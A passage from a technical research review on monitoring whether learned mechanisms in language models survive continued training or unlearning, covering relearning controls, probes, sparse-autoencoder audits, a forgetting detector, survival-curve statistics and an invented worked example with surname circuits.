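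Probes for German speech sounds gave similar results. They also worked on French-only models, so the evidence is how much better they worked on models that had once learned German. That difference was largest in the first four layers and absent from the last four, so a monitor with a single probe in a late layer would have missed it.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) applied the same logic to single facts. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". For each fact, a control model saw both names as often as the first model did, but never together, and a third model learned a wrong answer, such as a different element for Myrorak. All three models then trained on about 3,000 new facts, and then briefly on the original fact.

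The models that had once learned a fact needed only 0.7 fewer updates than the controls, or about 18 percent of the nearly four updates needed to teach a new fact from scratch. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so familiarity with the question doesn't seem to explain the difference. The models that had learned the right answers still slightly favoured them before retraining, but they needed fewer updates even after Zhou adjusted for this.

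Relearning speed also provided information that behaviour did not. The models' lead on the old facts shrank and then partly rebounded during one stretch of training, but their relearning advantage stayed almost constant.

Retraining can improve performance by teaching the material again, and without a control model that never saw the material, this can look like recovery. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, call forgetting reversible if brief retraining brings performance close to the original. In one case, deliberate unlearning lowered accuracy on the target texts from 78.9 to 71.0 percent, and retraining on those texts raised it to about 77. The same retraining might have raised accuracy as much in a model that had never seen the texts.

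Holding out the tested questions doesn't always solve this. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. The model was older than the benchmark, so it couldn't have known the answers, yet it improved substantially on questions left out of training. The questions evidently share regularities that help with guessing.

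Prompts can also contain the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that an optimised prefix of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers recovered in an earlier attack. One such prefix was optimised on a copy of the model that had memorised the test, and it raised the unmodified model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. Success with an ordinary rewording of the prompt is therefore much better evidence that an ability survived than success with a prefix found by search.

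### What audits of unlearning can and can't detect

Developers sometimes remove knowledge on purpose, so researchers know what to look for afterwards. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 12 methods for removing one class from an image classifier. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to that class, then moved those features in the unlearned model towards their values in the original. For most methods, doing this in at least one layer raised accuracy on the removed class above 80 percent. They conclude that these methods only suppress knowledge of the class rather than deleting it.

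Their control makes this hard to accept as it stands. A pretrained model fine-tuned only on the other classes also "recovered" to between 96 and 100 percent on one dataset. Jang and colleagues attribute this to features left over from pretraining. But the procedure also adds ten times the difference between the two models' feature values to the unlearned model's values. If a feature has a value of 3 in the original and 1 in the unlearned model, the audit sets it to 21. A signal that strong, taken from the original model, could produce the right class on its own. The audit can therefore show that later layers still respond to the old features, but not that the model still computes them.

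*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) uses a safer design, comparing each unlearned model's representations with those of the original model and of a model retrained without the target data. Most unlearned models stayed closer to the original.

Seo and Kim's November 2026 paper, *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, shows how a fall in the target score can mislead. They studied LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which writes by repeatedly filling in a partly masked text. In each of three layers, they picked 64 autoencoder features that fired more on cybersecurity texts than on general ones, and trained the model to reduce its activity along those features' directions. At a strong setting, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 43.0 to 26.8 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

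Suppressing random features from the same dictionary lowered the score to 30.2 percent, so about four fifths of the drop did not depend on which features were chosen. The model also returned an empty answer to 91 percent of cybersecurity prompts, so we can't tell from the score whether it had lost the knowledge or had only stopped answering. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) likewise reports that features from standard autoencoders are poorly selective, and that removing them damages other knowledge almost as much as the target knowledge.

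The choice of features was noisy. When Seo and Kim repeated the selection on resampled texts at the same stage of writing, the Jaccard similarity between the selected sets was only 0.49 to 0.54. Between early and late stages it was 0.14 to 0.26, low enough to indicate a real difference.

### A complexity score for single heads

The local learning coefficient, which Carroll and colleagues used to compare whole solutions, also has a version for parts of a network. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it as

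λ̂ = nβ · (average of ℓ(u\*, v) − ℓ(u\*, v\*))

v\* stands for the trained weights of one head, and u\* for all the model's other weights, which stay fixed. The average is over many slightly altered versions v of the head. ℓ is the loss on a chosen kind of text, and nβ is a scaling factor. A high value means the head's weights have to be set precisely for the model to do well on that text.

In a two-layer transformer, heads with the same role had similar score curves over training. Two induction heads had nearly equal scores on general text, but one scored clearly higher on code. Ablation confirmed that this head mattered more for patterns involving punctuation and special characters. Because researchers can compute the score without first knowing what a head does, it could flag changes that nobody thought to test for.

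It is much less suited to identifying what kind of loss has occurred. If the score for an induction head falls on texts with repeated names, the head's weights matter less there, but the cause could be suppression, repurposing, migration or erosion. The estimate also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the training loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the values. In toy networks, the unrefined coefficient has drifted more in a setting where features did not reorganise than in one where they did, so drift alone is weak evidence that a circuit has formed or dissolved.

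### The proposed real-time detector

*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* proposes to do the whole job automatically. Every 100 training steps, the detector measures how well the model's final hidden states match the right outputs for old tasks (alignment, A) and estimates how easily performance could return (reversibility, R). With ΔP as the drop in performance, it computes

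S = 0.4(1 − A) + 0.4R + 0.2ΔP

If S is above 0.6, the detector indicates spurious forgetting when R is also above 0.6 and true forgetting otherwise. The paper reports 86 to 91 percent accuracy.

The tests covered two text-classification datasets and four Qwen models, and each run's label came from its training recipe. Runs with the lowest 30 percent of layers frozen counted as spurious forgetting, and runs with ten epochs of training and little old data counted as true forgetting. But R partly measures how similar the representations have stayed, and freezing layers keeps them similar. The detector may therefore have learned to tell the two recipes apart, which is easier than telling whether a model trained in the ordinary way has lost something.

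The formula also makes true loss harder to detect, because lower reversibility lowers S. For one model after ten epochs, the paper reports an average R of 0.45 and a performance drop of 0.43. With those values, S passes the alarm threshold of 0.6 only if alignment falls below about 0.17, so an ability could erode badly without triggering the alarm.

Detection added about 5 percent to computing time, and the full system, including repairs, added about 12 percent. Both figures are for small classification tasks. The method also needs examples from every old task.

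### A monitoring procedure

No published system combines these instruments, but their strengths and failures suggest how to do it:

1. Choose the mechanisms before the new training starts, so that the choice doesn't favour survivors. Include some that the new data exercise, some whose inputs occur without their outputs mattering, and some that the data never touch.
2. Plant a few hundred invented facts or rules early on and withhold matched ones, as in Zhou's design. The withheld ones provide a never-learned control inside the same model, which is otherwise very hard to obtain for a large model.
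3. At each check, record the behaviour as a margin or loss, the accuracy of a freshly fitted probe, the damage from ablation, and, less often, relearning speed. Record general performance as well. Zhou found one training recipe that almost removed the behavioural difference between learned and unlearned facts, but only by wrecking the model.
4. Measure each checkpoint at least twice with different prompts, and repeat relearning runs with different seeds.
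5. Ablate the old components, those found in a fresh search, and random sets of the same size.
6. Run every relearning test on a copy of the weights, and keep all test prompts out of the training data.

Setting thresholds before measuring the noise can make a study's results unusable. Zhou had planned to treat two models as equivalent if the distance between their answer distributions was below 0.03. But models that differed only in random seed were 0.04 apart, so even they would have failed the test.

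If a mechanism does fail, grafting layers from an older checkpoint can help locate the change.

### References, gaps and survival curves

When a run has no final checkpoint, comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one misses slow losses. Suppose a circuit loses 1 percent of its effect every week and the measurement noise is 3 percent. No weekly drop will stand out from the noise, but after a year 41 percent of the effect will be gone. The monitor should therefore also compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the checkpoint at which the mechanism was strongest. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high, so that checkpoint should be measured again with fresh prompts before it becomes the reference. Crosscoders are hard to use for this because each one covers only the checkpoints it was fitted to, and refitting can change the measured history of older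 features.

The spacing of checks matters just as much, because widely spaced checks can miss a temporary drop. With widely spaced checkpoints, Zhou's models seemed to come closest to forgetting at step 250, where their lead over the controls was 1.1 to 1.5 nats. Denser checkpoints showed that the lead had dropped to about 0.4 nats around step 100 and then partly recovered. Checks should be frequent just after a change in the data or the learning rate, for example at steps 10, 20, 40 and 80, and can then spread out. Because suppression is fast and erosion is slow, the later checks should continue long after the behaviour has settled.

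Even then, a loss happened somewhere between two checks, and many mechanisms will still be working when someone writes the report. Survival curves suit such data better than dates of loss. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Zhou used for relearning times, is

S(t) = Π (1 − d_i / n_i)

where n_i is the number of mechanisms still under observation and working before check i, and d_i is the number lost by that check. Take 40 invented mechanisms, of which two fail in the first three months. Another ten joined the programme late and have only three months of data. If four of the remaining 28 fail in the next three months, estimated survival at six months is 0.95 × 24/28, or 81 percent. Simply counting six failures among 40 would give 85 percent, because it treats the ten latecomers as if they had lasted six months.

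The survival curve treats a loss as final, but some losses reverse. In Palit and colleagues' transformer, for example, recall of old facts dropped and then recovered. One solution is to count a loss only after it has lasted for a set number of steps, and to plot the share of mechanisms working at each checkpoint next to the survival curve. A loss that starts near the latest checkpoint is provisional until it has lasted that long.

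### False alarms and cost

A threshold of two standard deviations gives a false alarm in about 2.3 percent of tests. With 200 mechanisms, that is four or five false alarms at every check. If a second measurement has to confirm each alarm, the rate falls to about one false alarm in every ten checks, provided the errors in the two measurements are independent. They would not be independent if both measurements used the same prompts.

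The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Plantinga and colleagues applied to their comparisons, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share, and counts the k smallest as alarms. With 200 tests and q = 0.1, a single alarm must have a p-value of at most 0.0005. The procedure controls the share of false alarms only within each check. False alarms keep accumulating in a run without an end, so the developer also needs a limit on how many alarms to investigate each month.

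Stricter thresholds miss more real losses. Adding artificial declines to real measurements, much as Wilam added artificial settlings, would show how large a loss must be for the monitor to detect it.

Behavioural tests and probes mostly need only forward passes through the model, so they can run at every check. Relearning takes far more compute. With 200 mechanisms, a control for each, three seeds and the 64 updates that Zhou allowed, one check would take 76,800 updates. It makes sense to reserve relearning and full circuit searches for mechanisms that the behavioural tests or probes flag, plus a random sample of those they don't. The random sample is needed to estimate how often the behavioural tests and probes miss a loss.

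### Reading the pattern

The table gives the typical result for each outcome. "Little" and "large" are relative to ablating random components.

| Outcome | Old behaviour | Freshly fitted probe | Ablating the old components | New search | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Stops | Still works | Little effect | Nothing that drives the behaviour | Usually faster than the control |
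| Repurposing | Stops or weakens | Varies | Little effect on the old task, large on another | Old components, in a different circuit | Often faster, if parts are reusable |
| Migration | Steady | Still works | Little effect | New components with a large effect | Not needed |
| Erosion | Stops | No better than on the control | Little effect | Nothing above random | No faster than the control |

Real cases can mix these patterns. Relearning can be slow after strong suppression, as it was for some of Luo and colleagues' deleted grammar rules, so slow relearning supports erosion only if the probe has also failed.

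Suppose a developer updates a small model every week with documents that shorten surnames to initials after the first mention. The developer tracks the circuit that continues "Tobias" with "Wren". The control is a twin model trained on the same text but without any repeated names. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Noise | Week 0 | Week 10 | Week 30 | Week 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
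| Logit lead of "Wren" over the next candidate | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.9 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Fresh probe for "preceded by Tobias" (control: 61%) | 2 points | 97% | 96% | 95% | 62% |
| Lead lost by ablating the original heads | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lead lost by ablating the newly found heads | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Lead lost by ablating random heads | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Updates needed to relearn (control: 100) | 6 | – | – | 55 | 98 |

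By week 10 the function has moved from the original heads, which now hardly matter, to others that a new search finds. The lead hasn't changed.

By week 30 the model assigns a higher probability to "W." than to "Wren". Neither set of heads affects the lead, which fits suppression, repurposing and erosion equally well. The probe and the fast relearning point to suppression. To check for repurposing, the developer ablates the week-10 heads on a range of other tasks and finds that this does no more damage than ablating random heads does.

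At week 60 the output looks almost the same as at week 30, but the probe does no better than on the twin, and the head start in relearning is within the noise. This matches the pattern of erosion, though a more flexible probe should confirm it. The developer can tell only that the loss happened between the two checks. The saved week-30 checkpoint would still relearn the names in 55 updates, but going back to it would discard 30 weeks of other training.
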